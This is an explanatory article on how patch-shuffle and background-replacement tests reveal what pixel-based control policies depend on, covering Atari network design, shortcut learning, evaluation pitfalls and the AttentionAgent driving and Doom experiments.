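# Patch Shuffling and Background Changes as Tests of What Vision-Based Control Policies Rely On

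## What pixel-based policies see and where spatial layout enters

Patch shuffling and background replacement test what a vision-based control policy relies on. A pixel-based policy is a learned function that maps images to actions. It takes the screen of a video game, or the view from a camera on a car or robot arm, and returns a joystick move, a steering angle or a gripper motion. Training determines which parts of the image matter, so a policy that scores well may depend on the layout of the scene, on what small regions contain, or on something incidental such as the colour of the sky. To find out which, researchers change one of these in the image and measure how the behaviour changes. Patch shuffling cuts the image into small rectangular blocks (patches) and rearranges them. Background replacement changes the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task. Interpreting the results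 requires some knowledge of how an image becomes an action and where in the network the scene's layout can affect the result.

### From screen to action

The standard design comes from Atari games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) presented what they describe as the first deep network to learn control directly from raw pixels by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal. They converted the emulator's 210 × 160 colour frames to greyscale, then shrank and cropped them to 84 × 84. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so they stacked the last four frames as an input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers.

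A convolutional encoder processes this stack. Each layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at each position, using the same weights everywhere. Each filter outputs a feature map, a grid of values that coarsely preserves the image's layout. In the version of the network in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the last of three such layers outputs 64 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. A flattening step turns these 3,136 values into one list. A dense layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, reduces the list to 512 values, and a final layer outputs one number per possible action.

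In the Atari network, those last numbers estimate the future reward that each action would bring, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Other policies output probabilities over actions directly. In both cases the aim is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, which *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) writes as J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s under the policy π, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Some researchers instead use evolution, trying many variants of the weights and repeatedly moving towards those that score well.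 Behaviour cloning needs no reward, because it trains the network to reproduce the recorded actions of another policy or of a person.

None of these training signals indicate why an action was good. A network gets the same +1 reward for returning the ball whether it responded to the ball or to something that happened to coincide with it.

### Three kinds of information on one screen

Pong, one of the seven games in the 2013 work, is a simplified version of table tennis. The agent's paddle moves up and down near the right edge of the screen, the opponent's moves near the left, and a ball travels between them. The score appears at the top. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) divided the 84 by 84 pixel screen into patches of 6 by 6 pixels, giving 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

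*Local content* is what a single patch shows, regardless of where it lies. One patch holds part of a paddle, another holds the ball, and most hold plain background. Each patch covers all four stacked frames (6 × 6 × 4 = 144 numbers), so its content includes a little motion, such as the ball entering or leaving the patch. *Relative arrangement* is where the parts of the scene lie with respect to one another, such as the ball being higher than the agent's paddle. *Absolute position* is where something lies in the image frame, such as the ball being 30 pixels from the top. Shifting the whole picture down by six pixels changes every absolute position but not the ball's height relative to the paddle.

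Good play in Pong depends mostly on relative arrangement, since the paddle should move up if the ball is going to arrive above it. A network can detect this arrangement in more than one way. It might respond to the configuration "ball above paddle" wherever it occurs in the frame, or it might measure the heights of the ball and paddle from the edge of the frame and in effect subtract one from the other. Both methods produce the same actions on an unaltered screen, but the actions may differ on a shifted screen if the network that compares heights has only learned to handle those that occur in the normal game. So saying that a policy "uses layout" doesn't specify which kind of layout it uses, and the difference matters for several of the experiments on games and robots.

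### Where layout enters a network

Convolutional layers capture local content and short-range arrangement. Because a filter has the same weights at every position, the value of its response indicates that a pattern is present but not where it is. Stacking layers widens the region that each value depends on. The filter sizes and step lengths in the textbook's Atari network imply that each of the 49 cells in the final grid depends on a 36-by-36-pixel window, with neighbouring windows starting 8 pixels apart. If the ball and the agent's paddle fall inside one window, the convolutional layers can register their arrangement. The two paddles in Pong are more than 36 pixels apart, so no single cell covers both, and the network can only combine information about them after the convolutional layers.

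Absolute position comes in after flattening. Sokar and Castro (2025) describe the general case in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the encoder's output has height H, width W and C feature maps, each unit in the first dense layer needs H × W × C weights, with a separate set for every position in the grid. In the Atari network, this layer has 7 × 7 × 64 × 512 weights, or about 1.6 million, some twenty times as many as the three convolutional layers combined. A ball in the top left cell and the same ball in the centre cell affect the output through different weights, and training has to set each group of weights from experience with balls in that position. The proportions are similar in the larger Impala-CNN, a 15-layer encoder common in this research. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 parameters in it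 for a 64 by 64 image, with 83.76% of them in the layer after flattening. Global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, removes the grid and most of this dependence on position.

Position information can also enter at the borders of the image. Many image networks surround their input with zeros so that the feature maps keep their size. Filters near the edge respond to those zeros, and later layers spread the effect inwards. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze networks already trained to classify photographs and trained only a small module on top to output a map of horizontal position. With features from a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, the module's output had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true map. With the raw image alone, the correlation was 0.01. *Position,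 Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) traced the effect to zero padding and found that networks without padding do not encode position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information can survive in the channels, the separate feature maps, even after global pooling reduces each one to its mean. The Atari network in the textbook has no padding, so absolute position enters only at the flattening step, but other encoders have to be checked.

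Transformers, the other main family of image networks, handle layout differently. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector. The network then adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's slot in the grid. A patch that moves to another slot therefore gets a different position embedding.

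The patch vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, an operation that weights each input by its computed relevance to the others. For each patch vector the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. One can think of the query as a description of what would be relevant to this patch, the key as a description of what a patch offers, and the value as the information it passes on. The procedure for patch i runs as follows:

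1. Take the dot product of its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every patch j. The result is a relevance score for each j.
2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query, and apply the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
3. Output the weighted sum of the values, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

These steps do not use the position of patch j. A patch in the far corner can get as much weight as an adjacent one, and reordering the input vectors only reorders the outputs in the same way. If the queries are fixed and do not depend on the image, as in Tang and Ha's design, the output is the same for every order, which is called permutation invariance. In a vision transformer, the arrangement of the patches therefore enters through the position embeddings. These contain no information about two-dimensional layout at the start of training, and Dosovitskiy and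 colleagues point out that the network must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. The layout inside a patch enters through the linear map, which has a separate weight for every pixel of the patch, so rearranging whole patches does not change the map's output for each one.

### Shortcuts and observational overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in the training photographs. A policy takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts good actions in training but is not what makes them good. Test images from the same source as the training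 images will not expose the shortcut, because the cue still predicts correctly there.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of this problem that is specific to control. *Observational overfitting* is a policy's dependence on visual features that do not affect the task's dynamics or reward. In the paper's notation, the agent observes φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)), where s is the true state of the game, such as the coordinates of all objects. The function f renders the features that matter and is the same in every level, g_θ renders decoration that varies with the level θ, and h combines both into one image. A policy is overfitted if its actions change when only θ changes.

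A linear example from Song and colleagues shows why training does not rule out reliance on decoration. Suppose the best action is Ps, for some fixed matrix P, and suppose that in a single training level the relevant and decorative parts of the observation each contain enough information to recover s. A policy can then take a share α of its action from the relevant part and the remaining 1 − α from the decoration. Its output, αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps, is correct for every value of α. In a new level the decoration encodes s differently, and only the policy with α = 1 still acts correctly. Song and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the decorative component in a one-step version of the problem.

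They also found the effect in a real game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affect the output, highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. This shows that the scoreboard is sufficient in training, but not that an agent with the full screen depends on it. Better evidence came from covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, which modestly raised mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, against a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

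Whether a policy uses spatial structure or local content is independent of the earlier question of whether it has understood the scene or relies on superficial cues. The colour of a traffic light is local content, and a driving policy ought to use it. A policy that uses the position of the clouds in *Sonic* relies on spatial structure, but it is taking a shortcut, because the clouds drift backwards as the character runs forwards and their position in the frame therefore tracks progress through the level.

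Geirhos and colleagues give a clear example of a spatial shortcut. They trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have used shape, size or location to classify the training images. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, by design, could not have taken this shortcut. That seems too strong for the networks in this field. An Atari-style network is convolutional up to the flattening step and fully connected after it, with separate weights for each cell of the feature grid, so it can learn that "top right means star". Elsewhere in the article, they make the milder claim that convolutions make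 location *harder* to use, which fits this architecture better.

A Pong policy that relies on the absolute heights of the ball and paddle is a borderline case. It uses layout and the objects that matter, but it may fail when the image shifts by a few pixels. Whether that is a shortcut depends on whether one regards the shifted screen as the same game, which can't be determined from the training data.

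## How patch-shuffle and background tests are made and read

Patch-shuffle and background tests compare a trained policy's score on altered images with its usual score. They are easy to program but harder to interpret. The result of a shuffle test depends on patch size, how often the patch order changes, and where in the network the shuffling happens. A policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to layout.

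### The shuffle step by step

With the patch size that Tang and Ha chose for Pong, the procedure is:

1. Cut the stack of four 84 by 84 frames into its 14 by 14 grid of 6 by 6 pixel patches, 196 in all.
2. Draw a random permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 196, with every order equally likely.
3. For each slot i in the grid, insert the patch that came from slot σ(i).
4. Give the policy the rearranged picture, carry out its action in the ordinary, unshuffled game, and apply the same σ to the next observation.
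5. Play many episodes, drawing a new σ for each, and compare the mean score with that of normal episodes.

Every patch keeps its content, including the motion visible across its four frames.

Shuffling preserves very little of the layout. Each patch has a 1 in 196 chance of landing in its own slot, so on average one of the 196 stays in place. The grid has 14 × 13 = 182 pairs of left-right neighbours. After the shuffle, the two patches in such a pair are equally likely to occupy any of the 196 × 195 ordered pairs of slots, and 182 of these put them side by side in the original order. The expected number of pairs that remain neighbours in that order is therefore 182² / (196 × 195), or about 0.87. The same holds for vertical neighbours. On average, a patch moves about 4.6 rows and 4.6 columns, or 28 pixels in each direction.

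Coarse grids give a much weaker test. In an n by n grid, two neighbouring patches keep their relative position with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 1 in 210 for the Pong grid but 1 in 6 for a 2 by 2 grid. A shuffle leaves one patch in place on average, whatever the grid size, and in a 2 by 2 grid one patch is a quarter of the picture.

### Patch size, timing and the place of the shuffle

Patch size determines what counts as local content. If the patches are large enough to hold both the ball and the paddle, a shuffle can leave their arrangement intact. If they are single pixels, each patch contains only the brightness of one point over four frames. Tang and Ha found that their network worked well with 6 by 6 patches and to some extent with 4 by 4, but failed with single pixels.

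Image classification shows how much the conclusion can depend on grid size. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, shuffled photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and asked both people and networks to name the object. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when the photographs were cut into a 3 by 3 grid, and 28% with a 6 by 6 grid. People kept about 97% and 76%. Someone who had tried only the 3 by 3 grid might have concluded that the network hardly needs spatial arrangement.

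The second choice is how long a permutation lasts. If it stays fixed for an episode, each part of the screen always appears in the same wrong place, so a policy with memory could in principle work out the new arrangement as it plays. Tang and Ha also drew new permutations during the episode, at intervals of between 25 and 500 steps, which leaves less time for that. If the policy receives stacked frames, all the frames in a stack need the same permutation, since otherwise the test also destroys the motion inside each patch.

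The experimenter can also shuffle something other than pixels. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turns images and an instruction into actions. Its image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors called tokens, which a language model then processes together with the words. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, applied three kinds of shuffle to the tokens of a driving model, independently at every time step:

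- Global shuffling moves the content of the tokens to other slots and leaves the position codes, which mark each slot's place in the image, where they are.
- Positional shuffling permutes the position codes and leaves the content where it is.
- Block-wise shuffling groups neighbouring tokens and moves each group as a unit, so that the arrangement inside a group survives.

Global and positional shuffling both pair each token's content with a random position code. If every token could attend to every other, the order of the sequence would not matter and the two shuffles would have the same effect on average. In language models, a token can usually attend only to earlier tokens, so any difference between the two results must come from that restriction or from chance.

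Shuffling tokens is also a milder intervention than shuffling pixels. The encoder has already processed the intact image, and its attention layers have passed information between patches, so a token may carry traces of where its patch lay. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), which changes only the position codes of vision-language models, cites earlier evidence that spatial information arises mainly in the vision encoder and is spread over all visual tokens. A policy that performs well with shuffled tokens may therefore still be using the layout of the scene.

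### What each test disturbs

Patch shuffling changes both the patches' arrangement relative to each other and their absolute positions in the image, so a policy's failure does not show which of the two it needed. Other changes to the image are more selective.

| Test | Local content | Relative arrangement | Absolute position | What else can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle | Kept inside patches, broken at their edges | Destroyed between patches | Destroyed | Artificial edges; a picture unlike any in training |
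| Translation (shifting the whole picture) | Kept, except at the border | Kept | Changed by the same amount everywhere | Objects pushed out of the frame; an empty strip along one side |
| Background replacement | Changed in the background only | Kept | Kept | A background that hides or resembles important objects |
| Occlusion (covering part of the picture) | Removed under the cover | Lost for covered objects | Kept for visible objects | A cover that looks like an object |
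| Recolouring | Colours changed, outlines mostly kept | Kept | Kept | Objects that no longer stand out from their surroundings |

Combining tests helps narrow down why a policy fails. If a Pong policy plays normally on a shifted screen but fails on a shuffled one, it probably doesn't depend on exact heights in the frame, and the change in relative arrangement more likely explains the failure. If it already fails after a shift of a few pixels, the shuffle result adds little, because the loss of absolute position could explain that failure too.

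He and colleagues instead sort perturbations by what they do to the visual signal. Channel-level perturbations replace the image with noise or remove it, information-level perturbations blur it or discard tokens, and structure-level perturbations are the shuffles. This scheme is suited to testing whether a model uses its camera at all, but it does not separate relative arrangement from absolute position.

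### Turning scores into a measure of reliance

He and colleagues report the relative change D = (M′ − M)/|M|, where M is the normal score and M′ the score under the perturbation. This works for measures that stay well above zero, but it can be misleading for Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A drop from 20 to 16 is a change of −20%, while a drop from 2 to −2 is a change of −200%, although both policies lost four points. Burgert and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing datasets by rescaling accuracy so that 0 is the accuracy of guessing and 1 is the accuracy on unaltered images. For a policy, the zero point could be the score of random play or the same policy's score with a blank image. The blank-image score matters most when the policy has other inputs, such as the car's speed, because a policy that ignores the camera will also seem unaffected by shuffling.

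The result also depends on whether the evaluation carries out the policy's actions. An open-loop evaluation only compares predicted actions with recorded ones. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) uses this method, scoring its blank-image and shuffled-image controls by the squared error of the predicted robot actions. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions determine the images it sees next. A single wrong steering command can take a car to a part of the road that the policy never saw in training, where it makes further mistakes. The final score may therefore collapse even if the shuffle directly altered only a few actions. Open-loop error doesn't have this amplification, but it gives equal weight to a harmless wobble and an equally large error that would cause a crash.

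### Unfamiliar input

If a policy trained only on normal screens has its score drop sharply on shuffled ones, it may have relied on the layout that the shuffle removed, or it may act poorly on any image so different from those it was trained on.

Tang and Ha illustrate the problem with an experiment that uses no images. In their cart-pole task, a controller moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, using five numbers such as the cart's position and the speed of the pole's rotation. An ordinary two-layer network averaged 593 points over 1,000 episodes. When they shuffled the order of the five numbers, it averaged 38. The network failed because each of its weights belongs to a particular slot, and the slots now held the wrong quantities. Lost spatial structure can't explain the failure, because the five numbers have no spatial arrangement. The weights in the dense layer of an Atari network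 are also tied to particular slots, so the network should also fail on shuffled patches, whether or not the policy has learned anything about how the objects in the scene relate.

Blank images don't solve this problem, because they are also unlike anything in training. They may even be more unfamiliar than shuffled images, which at least keep the original pixel values. A better control is an image that is about as unfamiliar as the shuffled one but keeps the original layout.

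### Artificial edges

Burgert and colleagues built a control for one unnatural feature of shuffled images, the visible seams between patches that were not originally adjacent. They shuffled each image, copied a two-pixel-wide strip along every seam (one pixel on either side), and pasted the strips onto the original image. The result has the grid lines of a shuffled image, but every patch is in its proper place.

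They compared this overlay with the full shuffle on three classifiers: ResNet-50 with basic training, ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design. Each cell gives accuracy with the grid lines alone, then accuracy under the full shuffle, both as fractions of accuracy on the unaltered images.

| Classifier | 2 × 2 grid | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
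| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.950 / 0.921 | 0.809 / 0.548 | 0.540 / 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.983 / 0.980 | 0.870 / 0.837 | 0.554 / 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.991 / 0.983 | 0.957 / 0.859 | 0.911 / 0.347 |

The full shuffle does more damage than the pasted lines alone in all nine comparisons, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the seams do not fully explain the losses. That seems right, but the seams may still account for much of the loss in some networks. On the 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone produce about half of the full shuffle's loss for the first network, two thirds for the second, and a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. These shares are rough because, as the team acknowledges, the lines also interrupt the outlines of objects. Still, the shares differ so much between networks that a correction measured on one can't be applied to another.

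The same team checked whether shuffling preserves texture by comparing the amount of fine detail before and after. Patch shuffling scored 1.000, but they capped the measure at 1, so it could not have detected any fine detail added by the seams between patches.

All of this concerns classifiers of single photographs, not control policies. Seam effects are probably larger on Atari screens, because the patches are much smaller. Two-pixel strips along the seams cover about 12% of a 224-pixel photograph in an 8 by 8 grid, but about 52% of an 84-pixel frame cut into 6-pixel patches. The overlay would therefore replace half the screen, which would make it a poor control. The filters in the first layer of the Atari network are 8 by 8 pixels, larger than a patch, so each response on a shuffled screen mixes pixels from at least four patches. The shuffle therefore disrupts the detection of small features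 as well as the arrangement of objects. Tang and Ha's network avoids this problem because it processes each patch separately before combining the results, so no filter crosses a seam.

### What a fair background change must preserve

A shuffle deliberately removes information that the task may require, whereas a background test is supposed to keep that information, so a policy that relies on it should not fail. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) require that the modifications in their own tests neither change the core mission nor cause a loss of critical information. In the notation of Song and colleagues, where the observation is h(f(s), g_θ(s)), only the decoration g_θ may change, and the new decoration must not cover up what f(s) shows.

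Their modifications show how to follow the rule in practice. In CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, they added a black bar 75 pixels wide to each side of the 800 by 1,000 pixel window. In another version, they placed a red blob at a fixed position north-east of the car, where it would cover less of the road because the car drives anticlockwise around a loop. In a game based on *Doom*, in which the player dodges fireballs, they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or put a block of text at the top of the screen, where it hid nothing critical. They tested trained agents in all of these versions without retraining them, so the tests were zero-shot.

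Whether a change is fair can also depend on whether the policy receives colour or greyscale images. In another CarRacing test, Tang and colleagues drew two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2 at the start of each episode. They added one to the red, green and blue values of the road and the other to those of the grass. The grass stayed greener than the grey road, so their agent, which received colour images, could still tell the two apart. In greyscale images, the same change could give road and grass the same brightness, and the edge of the road would disappear.

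### Testing a trained policy and training under the change

One way to find out whether the changed images still contain enough information is to train a new agent on them. This is a different experiment from testing an existing agent, and in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show how much the results of the two experiments can differ. They wrote a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then redrew it in several ways without changing its structure, reward or shortest route to the goal. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, who were not told the rules and could take part only once.

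They also trained reinforcement-learning agents from scratch on corresponding versions of a simpler game, because the full game was too hard. A reward only at the end gives agents little guidance, so they chose a training method that also encourages agents to explore unfamiliar situations.

| Version of the game | Mean time for people | Agents trained on a similar version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | Baseline |
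| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | No significant difference |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes | Not tested |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | No significant difference |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | No significant difference |
| As above, with a different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 minutes | Nearly twice as many interactions |
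| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | Not tested |

People already know about keys, ladders and enemies, so their results resemble those of a trained policy under changed conditions. The agents started with no such experience and learned each version as a new game. Their results show that the game remained about as learnable when its pictures lost their meaning. Dubey and colleagues did not test whether an agent trained on the original could keep playing after the pictures changed. They used the agents to check whether the redrawn versions had become visually more complex, which could also have explained the slower human times. They averaged over only five successful training runs, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. In the one clear exception, they attribute the difference to convolutional networks, whose shared filters favour treating things that look alike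 in the same way.

With shuffled screens, too, testing an ordinary policy measures how much it depends on the usual order, while training a network on them measures whether it can learn to play without that order. Tang and Ha note that training on randomly shuffled observations might produce a policy that roughly ignores order, if the network has enough capacity to memorise the patterns, but they built the invariance into the architecture instead. On cart-pole their network averaged 472 points in the normal order and 471 with shuffled inputs. Because of the design, these scores would be nearly equal whatever the network had learned. The score itself is informative because it shows how well a controller can do without a fixed order. It was somewhat below the ordinary network's 593, which Tang and Ha attribute to the time steps their network needs at the start of each episode to identify its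 inputs.

When a policy fails a background test, training a new agent on the new background can rule out missing information as the cause. If the new agent reaches the old score, the images still contain what the task requires. If it does worse, the cause is harder to identify, because the change may have removed something essential or only slowed learning, as it did for Dubey and colleagues' agents when every platform looked different.

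## AttentionAgent: a driving agent whose controller receives only patch positions

AttentionAgent, which Tang and colleagues presented in 2020, has a module that picks ten patches of the image using only what the patches contain. A separate network chooses the actions, and it receives the positions of those patches but no information about their contents. An experimenter can therefore tell partly from the design how much the layout of the image matters, whereas with most policies this has to be inferred from test scores.

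### The two tasks

CarRacing generates a new random track for every episode, and the agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The agent loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1000/N points for each of the N track tiles it visits. The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Car Racing*, gives the example of a lap finished in 732 frames, which scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points. An episode lasts at most 1,000 frames, so any complete lap scores at least 900. Researchers count the task as solved when the average score over 100 episodes is above 900.

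In the version of the CarRacing code that Tang adapted for the 2020 tests (Tang, in *car racing*), the camera follows the car, keeping it at the same spot in the lower part of the frame and turning the picture so that the direction of travel points up. The position of a road edge in the frame therefore also gives its position relative to the car. This makes a single position useful for steering, whereas a policy playing Pong has to compare two moving heights.

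DoomTakeCover takes place in a rectangular room, seen through the player's eyes. Monsters along the far wall throw fireballs, and more monsters appear over time, according to the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*. The player can only move left or right and earns one point for each time step survived. In the 2020 experiments, an episode lasted at most 2,100 steps, and an average score above 750 counted as solving the task.

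### From 529 patches to twenty numbers

The agent turns each frame into an action as follows:

1. It shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels, in colour.
2. It slides a 7 by 7 window across the frame in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 529 patches of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels.
3. It computes a query and a key of four numbers each for every patch, and from these a 529 by 529 table of attention weights, A = softmax(KQᵀ/√147). Each row adds up to 1.
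4. It adds up each column. Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote: every patch divides one vote among all the patches, including itself, and the column sum is the total that a patch receives.
5. It keeps the ten patches with the most votes, in order of rank.
6. It passes the coordinates of their centres, scaled to between 0 and 1, to the controller. This is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries an internal state from one frame to the next. It has 16 units and outputs the action.

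The agent leaves out the last step of ordinary self-attention, the weighted sum of values, and uses no position codes. The votes for a patch therefore depend on the pixels of that patch and the others, but not on where any of them are. If an experimenter shuffled the list of 529 patches, the agent would select the same ten in the same order, but the controller would receive the wrong coordinates for nearly all of them. The car would almost certainly leave the road, though Tang and colleagues did not run this test.

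The controller can drive without knowing what is at the ten positions. Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, explains this as an implicit agreement between the two modules, which develop together. If the vote always picks the same kind of thing, the controller does not need to identify it. The patches that Tang and colleagues sampled fit this explanation. In CarRacing, the patches with the most votes show the red and white markers at sharp bends, those with somewhat fewer show the edge of the road, and those with almost none are plain. Most of the chosen patches lie on the left side of the road, because the car always drives anticlockwise.

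Pinto's own agent needs even less information. It divides each frame into connected regions of similar colour and gives an LSTM only the two coordinates of one region's centre. That region is usually the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn. The agent averaged 910 points over 400 tracks.

### Why the agent was evolved

Gradient descent uses information about how a slight change in each weight would change the result. AttentionAgent's voting weights provide no useful gradient, because a slight change in them usually leaves the same ten patches selected and their coordinates unchanged. When the selection does change, the coordinates jump.

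Tang and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round, it draws 256 sets of weights from a normal distribution and tries each set in 16 episodes of CarRacing or five of DoomTakeCover. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favor the sets that scored best. This requires a table of how every pair of weights varies together, which limits the method to small networks.

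AttentionAgent has 3,667 weights: 592 for the queries, 592 for the keys and 2,483 for the controller. The number of query and key weights doesn't depend on the size of the image, because every patch uses the same ones. The table of weight pairs has about 13 million entries. For the PPO baseline in the same study, which has 445,955 weights, it would have about 200 billion. Tang and colleagues claim "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods". This is true of their world-model baseline, which has 4.7 million weights, but the PPO network is only about 120 times as large as AttentionAgent.

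Pinto puts the original training at 2,000 rounds of evolution, which would mean about 8.2 million episodes of CarRacing. A rerun with an eighth of that training averaged a score of 889, just short of the 900 mark.

### Zero-shot tests on CarRacing

Tang and colleagues tested AttentionAgent and three other trained agents on the recoloured tracks, the black side bars and the red blob. The world model agent compresses each frame into a short code, and a small controller acts on that code. It learns the code by reconstructing images. The genetic algorithm (GA) agent has the same architecture, but all of it is evolved for the game score. The PPO agent is a convolutional network based on the better of two solutions the team found online.

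The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 100 episodes.

| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

AttentionAgent has the highest score in every column, and its lead is large for the colours and the bars. With the blob, PPO lost only 10 points and the GA 26, differences too small to distinguish reliably from chance over 100 episodes, although Tang and colleagues write that the baselines fail. The standard deviations describe variation between episodes of one trained agent, so they don't indicate how much a second training run would have changed the ranking.

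Tang and colleagues attribute the world model's drop in performance to its training. A code that has to reconstruct the whole picture also includes its irrelevant parts, so changing those parts gives the controller a misleading code. The GA helps test this explanation because it has the same architecture without the reconstruction goal. It did much better than the world model with the bars and the blob, as the explanation predicts, but worse with the changed colours, so something else must have mattered there.

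AttentionAgent's results probably depend partly on which changes were tested. The bars are plain black, like the instrument panel at the bottom of every training frame, and plain patches get few votes. The colour change is also milder than it sounds, because in Tang's code the gap between the green and red values stays at 0.4 for the grass and 0 for the road in every episode. Queries and keys are weighted sums of pixel values, so they can depend on this gap and stay the same when the colours change. The code also includes a harder version that shifts the red, green and blue values independently, which can erase the gap. The 2020 paper reports no scores for that version.

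### DoomTakeCover and the rhythm explanation

In the Doom game, AttentionAgent scored 1,125 ± 589 in the original room, 934 ± 560 with higher walls, 1,120 ± 613 with a different floor and 1,035 ± 627 with a block of text on the screen. The world model, the only baseline in these tests, fell from 959 in the original room to 243, 218 and 240 under the same three changes. AttentionAgent's scores varied widely, partly because fireballs can approach from outside the field of view. Given this variation, the higher walls are the only change that probably lowered its score.

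The selected patches often lie on fireballs, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent attends to what matters. Pinto's experiments cast doubt on whether the controller uses those positions. One version of Pinto's agent passed its controller only the centre of a single region, the rightmost monster. This agent ignored the fireballs and moved left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It averaged 931, statistically indistinguishable from the 959 of AttentionAgent retrained on the same budget. Pinto suggests that AttentionAgent's controller may also rely mainly on rhythm. Another version of Pinto's agent, which passed on ten regions, scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, so more positions can help, although this version also had a larger network.

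If AttentionAgent moves mostly in a fixed rhythm, its stable score on a new floor is weak evidence of good attention, because an agent that ignored the screen would pass the same test. Testing it on a blank screen would help settle this, but neither study reports such a test. This doubt applies less to CarRacing, because a fixed rhythm of steering can't follow a track that changes every episode.

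The agent also selects patches on the panel at the bottom of the Doom screen, especially the portrait of the player's face. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. That seems doubtful, because the portrait never moves. Its coordinates are the same whenever the vote selects it, so the controller could store them in its weights. The portrait may instead fill a place in the top ten when there are few fireballs, and its selection would then signal to the controller that the view is fairly clear.

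### A second road, videos and noise

Larger changes to CarRacing made AttentionAgent fail. When Tang and colleagues drew a second, tinted lane next to the real one, the agent shifted its attention to the false lane, crossed over and drove there. They conclude that much of the agent's ability to cope with changes comes from "attending to the right thing, rather than from logical reasoning". The agent also had no reason to learn to tell the lanes apart, because the training tracks contained only one road. Following anything that looked like a road earned as much reward as following the road with the rewarded tiles.

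They also replaced the grass with online videos. With a cat video, the selected patches settled on the cat's white belly, and with footage of a fighting game, they settled on the fighters. The 2020 paper gives no scores for the videos, but Tang and Ha later measured the agent's performance with pictures as backgrounds.

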